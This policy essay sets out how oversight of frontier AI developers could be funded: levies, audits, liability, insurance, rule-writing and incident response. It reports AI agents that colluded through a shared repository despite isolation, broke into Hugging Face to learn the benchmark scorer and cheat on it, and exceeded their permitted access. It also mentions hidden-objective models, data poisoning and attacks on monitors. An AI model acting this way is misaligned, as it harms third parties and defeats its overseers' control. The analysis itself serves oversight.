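Industry can also pay for oversight through a levy, a compulsory charge that funds a public body. Companies that pay a levy, unlike those that hire private auditors, don't choose who examines them and cannot stop paying after a bad report. Capitol News Illinois reports that large developers will pay proportional fees to cover the cost of administering the new law. Illinois will thus fund its own office through a levy but let developers choose their auditors.

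A levy loses much of its advantage if companies can choose their supervisor. Before 2008, the Office of Thrift Supervision was funded by fees from the American savings banks it oversaw. A bank could move to or from the office by changing its charter, and the mortgage lender Countrywide moved there in 2007. Washington Mutual provided between 12% and 15% of the office's revenue, and the office did little to restrain the bank's lending before the bank failed in September 2008. Congress abolished the office two years later.

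Drug companies cannot choose another agency to approve their medicines in the United States, but they negotiate with the FDA every five years over fees and review deadlines, which gives them some influence over how the agency works. A legislature can reduce this influence by setting the fee itself and letting the agency spend the money without a yearly vote.

How much a levy on AI companies raises depends on whether it is based on profit or revenue. The European Union charges very large online platforms for supervising them, but caps the fee at 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company without profits pays nothing. A similar cap might exempt OpenAI and Anthropic while they are losing money. A levy of 0.1% of their revenue would raise about $131 million a year at their latest annualised sales, which is thirteen times CAISI's budget and more than the $100 million Obernolte proposed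 for it.

A levy could also pay for private auditors. Illinois could come close to the Gujarat system if it assigned auditors at random, perhaps from California's list of designated organisations, and paid them from the fees it already plans to collect. This would break the link between a bad report and the loss of a client more clearly than any of the AI arrangements in the table. The state would have to exclude auditors with conflicts of interest, and there might be few to choose from. Auditors also need time to learn how a developer works, so each assignment should probably last several years.

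Re-checking an audit of a model would be harder than re-checking one in Gujarat, where two engineers could measure the same chimney in the same way. Two honest teams may reach different conclusions about a model because one asks better questions. If the state re-checked one in five audits across ten developers, at $3 million per re-check, it would cost $6 million a year and require people as skilled as the auditors.

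A cheaper check is to plant a fault and see whether the auditor reports it. Anthropic tried something similar in 2025, when it trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three succeeded. The team that failed could query the model but had no access to its weights or training data.

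## Liability and insurance as oversight paid for by private parties

If the law makes an AI developer compensate the people its model harms, the developer has a reason to buy insurance. The insurer has a reason to find out how dangerous the model is, because it has to pay for the damage if it overlooks a fault, whereas an auditor may lose a client. Private companies would then pay for inspections that a public agency can't afford.

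### From damages to inspections

Suppose a company's AI agents have a 4% chance each year of causing $25 million of harm. If courts make the company pay, its expected cost is $1 million a year. A safeguard that halves the chance of an accident cuts that expected cost by $500,000 a year, so the company will buy the safeguard if the price is $300,000.

Insurance can remove the company's incentive to buy the safeguard unless the premium depends on it. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a premium that starts from the expected loss, adjusts it for the type of system and industry, and divides it by one minus the insurer's profit margin. With a margin of 20% and no adjustments, the company would pay $1.25 million for full cover. If the insurer charged that price with or without the safeguard, the company would gain nothing by buying it. Economists call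 this weaker incentive to be careful moral hazard. But if the insurer checks for the safeguard and lowers the premium to $625,000, the company will buy the safeguard to save $625,000.

The insurer also has its own reason to check, because if it charges everyone the same, careful companies will find cheaper cover elsewhere and leave it with the careless ones. It can refuse to insure a company, require regular tests or leave part of each loss uninsured. For AI agents, Trout and colleagues recommend performance tests and red teaming, in which specialists try to make a system fail, because records of past losses go out of date quickly. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in a larger market for such cover.

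An insurer's inspectors need enough skill to tell a safe client from a dangerous one, but they don't need to match the client's spending. They get access without legal powers because a company that won't answer their questions gets no policy, though this works only on companies that need one.

### When liability works better than regulation

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), the economist Steven Shavell identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation controls a risk better: who knows more about the risk, whether the firm could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run.

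Liability does well when the firm knows more than the regulator. In the model that accompanies his argument, Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, assumes that a regulator cannot tell dangerous firms from safe ones and has to set one standard for all. Safe firms then spend too much on precautions and dangerous ones too little. Under liability, each firm uses what it knows about its own risk and weighs the cost of care against

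expected payment = chance of an accident × chance of a suit × the harm or the firm's assets, whichever is smaller.

Under liability, a firm will take too little care if it expects to escape a suit, for instance because the harm is spread over many people or is hard to trace to its source. It will also take too little care if it could not pay for the damage.

AI developers usually know more than regulators about their own models, which favours liability. But a developer may not know about a dangerous ability it never tested for, and an intelligence agency may know more than the developer about who is trying to misuse such models. Shavell's model allows for such cases, in which a regulator can correct firms that underestimate the risk.

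Liability is also cheaper to enforce in one respect. Under the negligence rule, a court examines a firm's precautions only after harm has occurred, while a regulator normally checks them whether or not anything has gone wrong (Shavell 2012). If one model release in a hundred leads to a serious accident, a court needs to examine only that release, while an agency needs to examine all hundred. The court can therefore spend much more time on its case, though this advantage matters little if the accident is a catastrophe.

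Shavell found that combining regulation with liability is usually best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, and the threat of damages leads the more dangerous firms to exceed it, so the standard can be lower than it would be without liability. If firms have too little to lose in court, however, liability adds nothing and safety depends on the standard alone.

### Harms larger than the developer can pay for

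A firm is judgment-proof if it cannot pay the full damages for the harm it causes. Suppose a developer could pay $50 billion and its model might cause $1,000 billion of harm. The developer would then face one twentieth of the expected cost. If there were only a 50% chance that anyone would sue it successfully, it would face one fortieth.

A safety measure that costs $400 million and lowers the chance of this accident from 1% to 0.5% would prevent $5 billion of expected harm. Under strict liability, which makes a firm pay for harm even if it was careful, the measure would save the developer only 0.5% of $50 billion, or $250 million, so the developer would not pay for it.

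Shavell (1986) showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that the negligence rule can give a better result here. Under this rule, a firm that takes proper care owes nothing when an accident happens. If a court would count the $400 million measure as proper care, taking it saves the developer its whole expected liability of 1% of $50 billion, or $500 million, so the developer takes it. A developer that could pay only $20 billion would save only $200 million and would not take it.

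The negligence rule works only if somebody knows what proper care is. Courts can judge a surgeon against settled practice, but little settled practice exists for training a frontier model. Strict liability avoids that question, but it gives a firm a weaker incentive to take care when the harm exceeds the firm's assets.

#### How much the developers could pay

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion judgment, while most of the start-up developers would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and thought Anthropic might be able to raise the money.

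Those answers are out of date for the two largest start-ups, Anthropic and OpenAI. Each holds more than $130 billion, so it could pay $20 billion at once but could cover only about an eighth of a $1 trillion harm. Both have also committed to pay computing suppliers far more than they hold, and in a bankruptcy those suppliers would compete with victims for the company's assets.

Damages also leave out much of what a disaster costs. Trout and colleagues put the cost of the attacks of September 11, 2001, at about $150 billion in today's money, of which $56 billion was direct loss of life and property. Most of the rest came from frightened consumers and businesses spending less. American courts rarely make defendants pay for such losses, so a developer could face little more than a third of the cost of a similar disaster, even if it could afford to pay the full amount.

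Insurance cannot close a gap of this size. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial cover. If the developer with $50 billion bought that much, victims could recover $70 billion, or 7% of the harm instead of 5%. American property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus of about $1.1 trillion against all unexpected losses.

A judgment-proof firm also has less reason to buy insurance. Shavell gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of harm. For that person, 70% of the premium for full cover would pay for losses they would never have to bear. In his model, firms that care only about expected profit buy no cover. A legislature can make insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, found that compulsory cover tends to make firms more careful only if insurers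 can observe how careful they are. Otherwise it weakens their incentive to take care.

An insurer can easily check whether a developer keeps records of what its agents do, but it's much harder to check whether its managers would delay a profitable release because a researcher was worried.

### What insurers have achieved

In 2012, the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued that insurers often act as private regulators. They cited insurers that enforced safety codes, audited their clients, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws. Ten years later, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied that such successes were limited, and that insurers had also underpriced risks to win customers, failed to cooperate with each other, and encouraged clients to comply superficially or hide information. Trout, who summarises the dispute, thinks nobody denies that insurers sometimes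 reduce harm; the disagreement is about how often and under what conditions.

Steam boilers are one of the oldest examples. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began in 1866, when boiler explosions were common. Its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, so factory owners paid for inspections through their policies. The company's record is hard to judge because careful owners were probably more likely to buy insurance. Public rules were still needed, and Massachusetts adopted compulsory boiler rules in 1907, two years after an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton killed 58 people. But many American states now accept an inspection by an insurer's qualified engineer in place of one by a state official, which saves public money.

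Insurers also founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical equipment. In the 1990s, the laboratory wrote a standard for a device that cuts the power when wiring produces dangerous sparks, and the American electrical code soon required the device. Trout and colleagues report that home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though other changes in homes and wiring may explain part of the fall. The insurers' main contribution was a good standard, which public authorities then enforced.

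Insurers' claims files can be as useful as their inspectors. In the Closed Claims Project, researchers pooled records of malpractice claims to find out why patients were harmed. According to Trout and colleagues, the resulting practices helped to reduce deaths sharply and made insurance easier to get.

#### Nuclear power

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 is the precedent that writers on AI liability cite most often. After an accident at an American nuclear plant, commercial insurers pay for about the first $500 million of harm to the public. If the harm is greater, the operators of all American nuclear plants together contribute up to about $13 billion. The government is responsible for anything beyond that, although Congress would have to decide how much to pay.

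Because every operator contributes after an accident at any plant, each has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants. Operators also own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which covers damage to the plants themselves. Nuclear insurers have long varied their premiums by up to about 40% based on engineers' safety reports.

It is hard to tell how much of the nuclear industry's safety record is due to insurance, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission supervises the same plants. The commission has a budget of more than $900 million a year, over 90 times CAISSI's, and keeps inspectors at every operating plant. Nuclear power is therefore evidence that insurance can work alongside a well-funded regulator, but it doesn't show that insurance can replace one.

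The act also limits what operators have to pay, which helped the industry grow but reduced what it would lose in a very large accident. A similar law for AI would make developers easier to insure but would weaken their incentive to avoid the worst disasters.

#### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance supports Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts. Insurers relied for years on annual questionnaires, which clients often answered incorrectly. After a breach, clients and insurers sometimes used lawyers to keep the investigators' findings confidential, so that nobody could use them as evidence of negligence. This kept other companies from learning from the breach. Trout and colleagues expect the same to happen with AI unless the law requires disclosure.

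Trout argues that these results are mixed because insurers help most when a company has little other pressure to be careful. An airline that crashes loses passengers, so it has a reason to be careful even without an insurer. If a terrorist uses an AI model to attack people who never used it, the developer's customers may have no reason to leave. Competition for market share and overconfident founders can also lead developers to neglect the risk of such disasters. An insurer could correct for this, but only if it knew enough about the technology, and ordinary insurers have little experience with AI or catastrophes.

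### The AI insurance on sale

Insurers now bear much of the risk from AI agents but have not priced it. Most policies for professional mistakes, cyberattacks and general liability do not mention AI, so they may cover its failures by default. Nearly half of the underwriters in a survey at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

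Many insurers have responded by leaving the market instead of inspecting their clients. Since January 2026, standard American policy forms have let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed exclusions of their own. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms.

A few specialists sell policies for AI failures, such as false answers, leaked data and copyright infringement. Trout and colleagues found stand-alone policies with limits of up to $50 million, which is a tenth to a hundredth of what the largest business users will want. They think cover in the billions is possible by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards.

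These policies mostly cover companies that use AI, and they may do little to make developers more careful. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through paid interfaces, so one faulty model could lead to thousands of claims at once. Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses caused by a failure of the underlying model. An insurer that follows this advice will inspect how a bank set up its chatbot but has no reason to inspect the company that trained the model.

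AI developers have had trouble finding large insurance policies. In October 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Ordinary policies also exclude war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, so the disasters that worry safety regulators most are largely uninsured.

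### Liability law in the United States and Europe

The United States has no general federal law on liability for AI. People who blame a model for harm rely mainly on state law, under which they usually have to prove that the developer was negligent or sold a defective product. Courts have not decided whether a chatbot is a product. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother pursue product liability claims against Character.AI over her son's suicide, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 without a trial. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed or used an AI system from avoiding liability by arguing that the system acted on its own.

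California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not give injured people a new right to sue for breaches. But the documents they make developers publish could help a claimant show that a company ignored its own safety plan. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that secrecy about testing and safety measures makes it hard to establish who is liable after an accident, and proposes detailed safety records as a remedy.

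The European Union has done more to help claimants. Its new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was negligent. A court can order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult and the claim is probably right, the court can presume the defect, the causal link or both, unless the company proves otherwise.

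The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not damage to a business. A company that lost money because an AI agent broke into its network would have to rely on national law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but abandoned it in 2025.

### Proposals for stricter liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, wants tort law, the law of compensation for harm, to be the main way of governing frontier AI. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on people who have not agreed to them. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung would give tort law a smaller role, using liability mainly to fill gaps until governments introduce proper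 regulation.

The Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* outlines Weil's plan to impose strict liability, require more insurance for models with more dangerous abilities, and use punitive damages for risks that nobody can insure. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* compares frontier AI development to keeping wild animals or blasting with dynamite, activities for which American law already imposes strict liability.

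The most original part of Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* is its proposal to award punitive damages after a smaller accident that could have been much worse, because a court cannot collect from a developer bankrupted by a catastrophe. Suppose that releasing a model carries a 10% chance of a $10 million accident and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $100 million. If the court adds $1 billion in punitive damages whenever the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay 10% of $1 billion, which is also $100 million. This gives the developer the right incentive to prevent the catastrophe, through damages it can afford to pay.

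The main limit of this plan is that some catastrophes may happen without a smaller accident first. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil conceded that his proposed punitive damages would deter only large disasters associated with smaller, more likely ones. A developer might also focus on preventing the small accidents that lead to punitive damages while leaving the larger danger in place.

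Courts would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. If the developer's experts convinced the jury that the chance was one in a million instead of one in 10,000, the punitive damages would fall from $1 billion to $10 million, so the developer would have a strong incentive to spend heavily on experts. The US Supreme Court has also said that, under the Constitution, punitive damages should rarely be more than nine times the compensation. The $1 billion award in this example would be a hundred times the compensation.

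Insurers would prefer the opposite reform. Some scholars want to limit or ban punitive damages so that insurers can predict their losses, and to make one party exclusively liable so that fewer defendants argue over who pays. These changes would make cover easier to sell, but the developer would again bear only a small part of the cost of the worst accidents.

Trout proposes requiring developers to insure against catastrophes only, preferably through a mutual insurer owned jointly by a few large developers. He would not let a developer use an insurer it owns alone, because it would then be inspecting itself. If the annual premium were 1% of the cover, an illustrative rate, a $20 billion policy for one developer would bring in $200 million a year. By spending a tenth of that on inspections, the mutual would have $20 million to inspect that developer, twice CAISI's budget.

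A mutual might work less well for AI than for nuclear power. Most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate regions when they created theirs, so they lost little by sharing what they had learned about safety. AI developers compete for the same customers and would not want a competitor's engineers to learn how they train their models. A mutual with few members might also hesitate to impose a costly rule on the largest of them.

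### Suing a richer developer

In liability cases, injured people sue and pay their own lawyers, which supporters sometimes present as a way around the shortage of public money. But those people are much poorer than the developer, and most are poorer than a regulator. They also have to prove that the model caused the harm. About 2,000 people sued over illnesses they blamed on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In 1996, a federal judge rejected their claims because they had too little evidence that they had received enough radiation to make them ill.

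Causation may be even harder to prove for AI. When an agent makes a costly mistake, the fault may lie in the model, in the way a customer set it up, or in instructions someone hid on a web page that has since changed. Trout and colleagues point out that investigators often cannot tell which without detailed technical records, and the developer or its customer usually controls those records.

American lawyers often work for a contingency fee, a share of the damages, which they receive only if they win. This lets a poor client hire a good lawyer, but only when the likely damages are large. If someone lost $200,000 and the lawyer's share were a third, the fee would be at most about $67,000, which would cover little of the cost of reconstructing what an AI agent did.

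A class action combines many such claims. If 5,000 people each lost $200,000, the sum in dispute would be $1 billion and the lawyers could earn $333 million. Under Tullock's formula for contests, if neither side had an advantage in evidence, the lawyers would do best to spend about $63 million. The developer has three times as much at stake and would spend about $188 million. The claimants would win a quarter of the time, compared with 7% for the agency with a fixed $5 million to spend on a case of the same size. If the claimants' evidence were ten times as effective per dollar, they would win 77% of the time.

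Private money can therefore do more than a small public budget in a large case, but it is expensive. The two sides in this example together spend $250 million on a single dispute, twenty-five times CAISSI's annual budget. Shavell (2005) notes in *Liability for Accidents* that liability also takes up litigants' time and court resources.

A class action worked against a rich AI developer when the harm was easy to prove. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 works. The authors could identify the copied books from lists, and copyright law sets minimum damages even if an author cannot show a loss. People harmed by a model in different ways would struggle to form a class, because a court would have to examine each person's case. Companies can also use their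 terms of service to require customers to give up class actions.

Reversing the burden of proof helps claimants more directly, because the company has to pay for the evidence that its model was not at fault. It can also make a company pay for harm it did not cause when nobody can establish what happened. Europe's new rules reduce the cost of proof, but most European countries make the losing side pay the winner's legal costs, and many restrict contingency fees. Funding a case against an AI developer may therefore be a bigger obstacle for an injured European than proving it.

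Claimants often depend on someone else to discover the wrongdoing. Volkswagen agreed in 2016 to spend up to $10 billion buying back diesel cars and compensating their American owners. The owners' lawyers negotiated the settlement, but they had a case only because of the road tests and the regulators' pressure.

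## Which functions of oversight need money comparable to industry's

Auditors, insurers and injured people can take over part of a regulator's work, but they can't write binding rules or order a company to shut down a dangerous model. They also have little reason to pay for research that benefits everyone. Public bodies have to do these jobs, and the industry can afford far more lobbyists, researchers and engineers than they can.

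### Writing rules

The Volcker rule stops American banks from trading for their own profit and limits their stakes in hedge funds. Congress passed it in 2010 in response to the financial crisis and left regulators to work out the details. This was hard because a bank may buy the same bond to serve a customer or to bet on its price, and often only the trader's motive differs.

The Treasury and four regulators published logs of their meetings about the rule. The logs contain 449 entries for organisations and people who met officials between July 2010 and October 2011, when a draft was published. Financial institutions account for 351 of the entries, including 27 for JPMorgan Chase. Together with their law firms and trade associations, they account for 93%. The other 31 entries cover unions, public interest groups, researchers, the two senators who sponsored the rule, and Paul Volcker, the former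 Federal Reserve chairman who proposed it.

These entries overcount meetings, because a meeting with several companies produces an entry for each. But the imbalance lasted until the final rule in December 2013. Of the 20 organisations that had met most often with three of the agencies, 14 were financial institutions, three were law firms that represented them and one was their trade association, according to Sunlight Foundation's *Who met most with regulators to try to shape the Volcker Rule?* (2013).

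Handling all this lobbying did not take a huge budget. If every entry had been a separate meeting that took three officials three hours, the meetings would have taken about 4,000 hours in total, or a year's work for two people. Officials also received more than 8,000 letters before they drafted the rule, but about nine in ten were versions of one form letter from campaign groups. Excluding exact copies, the letters totaled about 521,000 words, which one person could read in 35 hours.

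More seriously, nearly all the useful detail came from the industry. Trade associations' letters averaged about 4,000 words and included legal arguments and data. Individuals who wrote their own letters averaged 86 words and rarely suggested how to interpret the rule. Hedge funds compete with banks' trading desks and could have offered an opposing view, but they mostly asked for a narrow rule too, because banks invest in them.

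In Skaperdas and Vaidya's model of a lawsuit, two sides pay for evidence and a judge weighs it. An agency that writes a rule is in the judge's position, so the gap between the industry and its critics matters most. The agency can narrow this gap by funding outside experts or doing its own analysis, without matching what the industry spends on lobbying.

We also can't tell from the number of meetings who got their way. In 2012, JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades that it had presented as hedges, which are meant to reduce risk. Despite all of JPMorgan's meetings, the final rule then required banks to tie their hedges to specific risks.

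Outsiders know much less about how the White House wrote its framework for testing AI models. It had invited public comments on its AI Action Plan in 2025 and received more than 10,000, but it circulated the framework privately. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that selected companies saw a draft and sent back changes. At a meeting in early August, the White House showed them the final version but did not let them photograph it. That version had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Publishing the draft and a list of meetings would have cost almost nothing, and independent researchers could then have pointed out the omission.

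More money also does little to speed up rule-writing. A federal rule typically takes two to three years from proposal to final form, according to CNAS (2025), a national security think tank. An agency can skip the comment period if it has good cause, and Congress can set a deadline. Both save time but give critics less opportunity to find mistakes.

### Research without training a frontier model

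Much safety research needs only a model that researchers can download. In October 2026, AISI published a study of open protein models whose developers had removed dangerous biological data before training. Removing the data worked as a safeguard, but further training could sometimes undo it. AISI has also attacked the systems that AI companies use to monitor their own models. That work required the companies' cooperation rather than a model of AISI's own.

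Other questions require researchers to train models from scratch, though not necessarily large ones. AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute studied how an attacker could corrupt a model by planting documents in its training data. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training such a model on 20 tokens per parameter takes about

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion = 2 × 10^22 calculations.

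This would cost about $46,000 at the chip price and utilisation with which Denain and Wu's method gave $22 million for 10^25 calculations. Even a small overseer could afford several such runs.

Shared public computers can handle larger experiments. Isambard-AI, a British supercomputer in Bristol, has 5,448 chips. On the same assumptions about chip speed and utilisation, it could train the 13-billion-parameter model in about four hours. But it would need more than two years to reach 10^26 calculations, the threshold in California's law, and other researchers couldn't use it during that time.

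Some failures appear only in a developer's newest models, so an overseer can't study them in smaller or older ones. It can study them if it can run the newest models and see how the developer trained them. It could require the developer to carry out the most expensive experiments, such as retraining a model without part of its data, under supervision. The overseer would need a budget like the developer's only if it had to repeat frontier training itself.

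### Emergency response and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI had been testing them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated through a shared software repository. About 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so they could cheat.

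OpenAI had far more money than any regulator, but it missed several chances to prevent the attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 5, responders found that agents had taken control of the repository. OpenAI made repairs and resumed its hacking tests two days later. The attack on Hugging Face's internal systems lasted from July 11 to 13, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until July 20. According to Reuters' sources, cited in Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026), OpenAI noticed what its agents had done only after someone had notified the FBI.

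#### What the investigators needed

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that commercial models refused to help because their safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open model, and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the model on its own computers also kept stolen passwords and other sensitive data inside the company.

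A public response team therefore needs a capable model on its own hardware before an emergency starts. A large open model might need one or two eight-chip servers, and renting each for a year costs about $140,000 at $2 per chip-hour. But Hugging Face could not tell from its records which model had attacked it. The link to OpenAI's agents emerged only after OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among those agents' files and the two companies compared their findings.

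METR's investigation was the closest thing to an outside inquiry at OpenAI. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site. They examined about 1,300 records of what agents did and interviewed nine researchers. METR used about $400,000 of free computing from OpenAI, which eventually let METR process up to 400 million tokens a minute. At $300,000 a year per person, the three investigators' time for six days would cost about $25,000. Even the American government's center for assessing new models could have paid for both from its $10 million budget.

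Getting permission was harder than paying for the work. OpenAI chose which dates the investigators could examine, ruled out an inquiry into its own response, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of its editorial decisions.

METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the records. The agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators. An investigator with more people and a different model could check the results better.

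A thorough inquiry needs more access than METR had. METR's recommendations include letting investigators run the models involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

#### Who could have taken charge

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, but no American agency had a clear duty to find out why the AI agents had attacked it. Axios pointed out that Congress has not passed a law saying who investigates AI incidents or how long an investigation should take. Lawyers at LawAI, a legal research institute, concluded that three of the four kinds of incident in California's reporting law did not cover the attack and doubted that the fourth did. What policymakers learn therefore depends on voluntary disclosure, according to IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging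 Face Incident*.

The federal government was also still working out how to respond to AI incidents. Two months before the attack, *AI Incident Response* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) presented its early plans, which included portable equipment for response teams. After the attack, a coalition of policy and safety groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation (MacKenzie, *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident*). Senator Hawley demanded OpenAI's internal records by October 1 and complained that the company had given outside investigators too little, according to CyberScoop. In Europe, the AI Office could not yet use its enforcement powers.

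An agency with the right power can act quickly at little cost. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency can order federal civilian agencies to fix or disconnect a system within hours or days. In 2024, it gave them two days to disconnect a vulnerable remote-access product. But it can't order a private AI company to do the same. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced ten days after the attack ended, would require developers to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most advanced systems, MeriTalk reported.

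Somebody must also be available to decide when to use that power. Keeping two specialists on duty at all hours takes about ten people, because each works roughly 1,760 of the 8,760 hours in a year. At $300,000 each, they would cost $3 million a year. An overseer with five specialists could respond only some of the time, but one with a hundred would probably not respond much faster than one with ten.

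### How each function depends on money

The table below sorts the functions by how their results depend on money. "Relative spending" means the function is a contest whose result depends on how much the overseer spends compared with the firm, "threshold" means the task has a minimum cost, and "coverage" means the overseer can reach more firms or cases with more money.

| Function | How results depend on money | Substitute that works | What the overseer still has to buy |
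|---|---|---|---|
| Writing rules | Threshold for the agency; relative spending between industry and its critics | Public drafts and meeting logs, evidence from outside experts | Staff who can test technical and economic claims |
| Gathering information | Coverage | Disclosure duties, compelled access, protection for whistleblowers | People to read and challenge the answers |
| Examination | Coverage, with a minimum of skill for each inspection | Records held by third parties, random inspections, audits with independent checks | Experienced examiners |
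| Evaluation | Threshold that rises as models take on longer tasks | Access to models, computing supplied by developers, shared testing tools | Specialists, secure facilities and comparisons with human performance |
| Litigation | Relative spending | Specific rules, compelled evidence, help from states and private plaintiffs | Trial lawyers and expert witnesses, sometimes for years |
| Research | Threshold that depends on the question | Open models, shared public computers, experiments run by developers | Researchers and some medium-sized training runs |
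| Emergency response | Threshold | Duties to report incidents, power to order a shutdown | Staff on call and a model on the overseer's own hardware |

Litigation is the only function in which an overseer competes directly with the firm's spending. An overseer that can afford an examination or a test may still have to give up a rule or a demand for access if it cannot afford to defend it in court.

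### A budget for overseeing five frontier developers

The budget below covers one year for an overseer with legal access to five developers' models. It pays for all seven functions, but not for the developers' own safety work or their audits.

- **Staff.** In the low case, the overseer has ten specialists for each developer and 30 others who write rules, do research and respond to emergencies. Each costs $300,000 a year, including overheads. The high case has 30 specialists for each developer and 100 others, at $500,000 each.
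- **Evaluation computing.** Each developer submits two models a year in the low case and four in the high case, and the overseer tests each with and without safeguards. Each test uses the 100 week-long tasks from the earlier example and costs $400,000 in the low case and $4 million in the high case.
- **Human comparisons.** The low case includes one set of expert attempts at week-long tasks, at $1.2 million, and one biology trial whose participants cost $2.6 million. The high case has five of each.
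- **Incident analysis.** The low case has one incident that takes as much computing as METR's investigation, or $400,000. The high case has five incidents that each take five times as much.
- **Secure facilities.** The figures of $5 million and $30 million a year are guesses. They cover isolated computers, guarded rooms and laboratory space.
- **Litigation reserve.** The overseer sets aside $5 million or $50 million for one large case.

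| Item | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | $24 million | $125 million |
| Evaluation computing | $8 million | $160 million |
| Human comparisons | $3.8 million | $19 million |
| Incident analysis | $0.4 million | $10 million |
| Secure facilities | $5 million | $30 million |
| Litigation reserve | $5 million | $50 million |
| **Total** | **$46.2 million** | **$394 million** |

Anthropic's operating costs will be about $52 billion in 2026 if its fourth quarter costs as much as its third. The low budget is 0.09% of that and the high budget is 0.76%. The American center has about a fifth of the low budget. AISI has roughly $80 million, which is between the two budgets, but it does not write rules or take companies to court.

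The staff numbers are ambitious for Europe. Soares reported that the AI Office's safety team had 38 people in July 2026 and that the Commission had proposed adding another 38 staff for enforcement. Even if all the new staff joined the safety team, it would have 76 people, slightly fewer than in the low case. The overseer might therefore struggle to spend the high budget well for several years.

We can find out which assumption matters most by raising each one from its low value to its high value while leaving the others unchanged.

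| Assumption | Low value | High value | Added to the low budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one test | $400,000 | $4 million | $72 million |
| Number of staff | 80 | 250 | $51 million |
| Litigation reserve | $5 million | $50 million | $45 million |
| Secure facilities | $5 million | $30 million | $25 million |
| Cost per employee | $300,000 | $500,000 | $16 million |
| Sets of human comparisons | 1 | 5 | $15.2 million |
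| Incident analysis | $0.4 million | $10 million | $9.6 million |
| Number of tests | 20 | 40 | $8 million |

The total depends most on the cost of a test, which could go well beyond this range. At the highest token price in the earlier example, one test would cost $20 million and the high budget would rise to about $1.03 billion, which is still only 2% of Anthropic's costs. If token prices stayed constant and tasks lengthened at the slower of the two rates considered earlier, the cost of computing for evaluations in the high budget would rise from $160 million to about $940 million in a year.

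If the law required developers to supply the computing for official tests, the high budget would fall to $234 million. The five companies would together pay about $24 million for that computing if the others' costs were similar to Anthropic's. The overseer would still have to make sure the developers ran the right model and did not alter the results.

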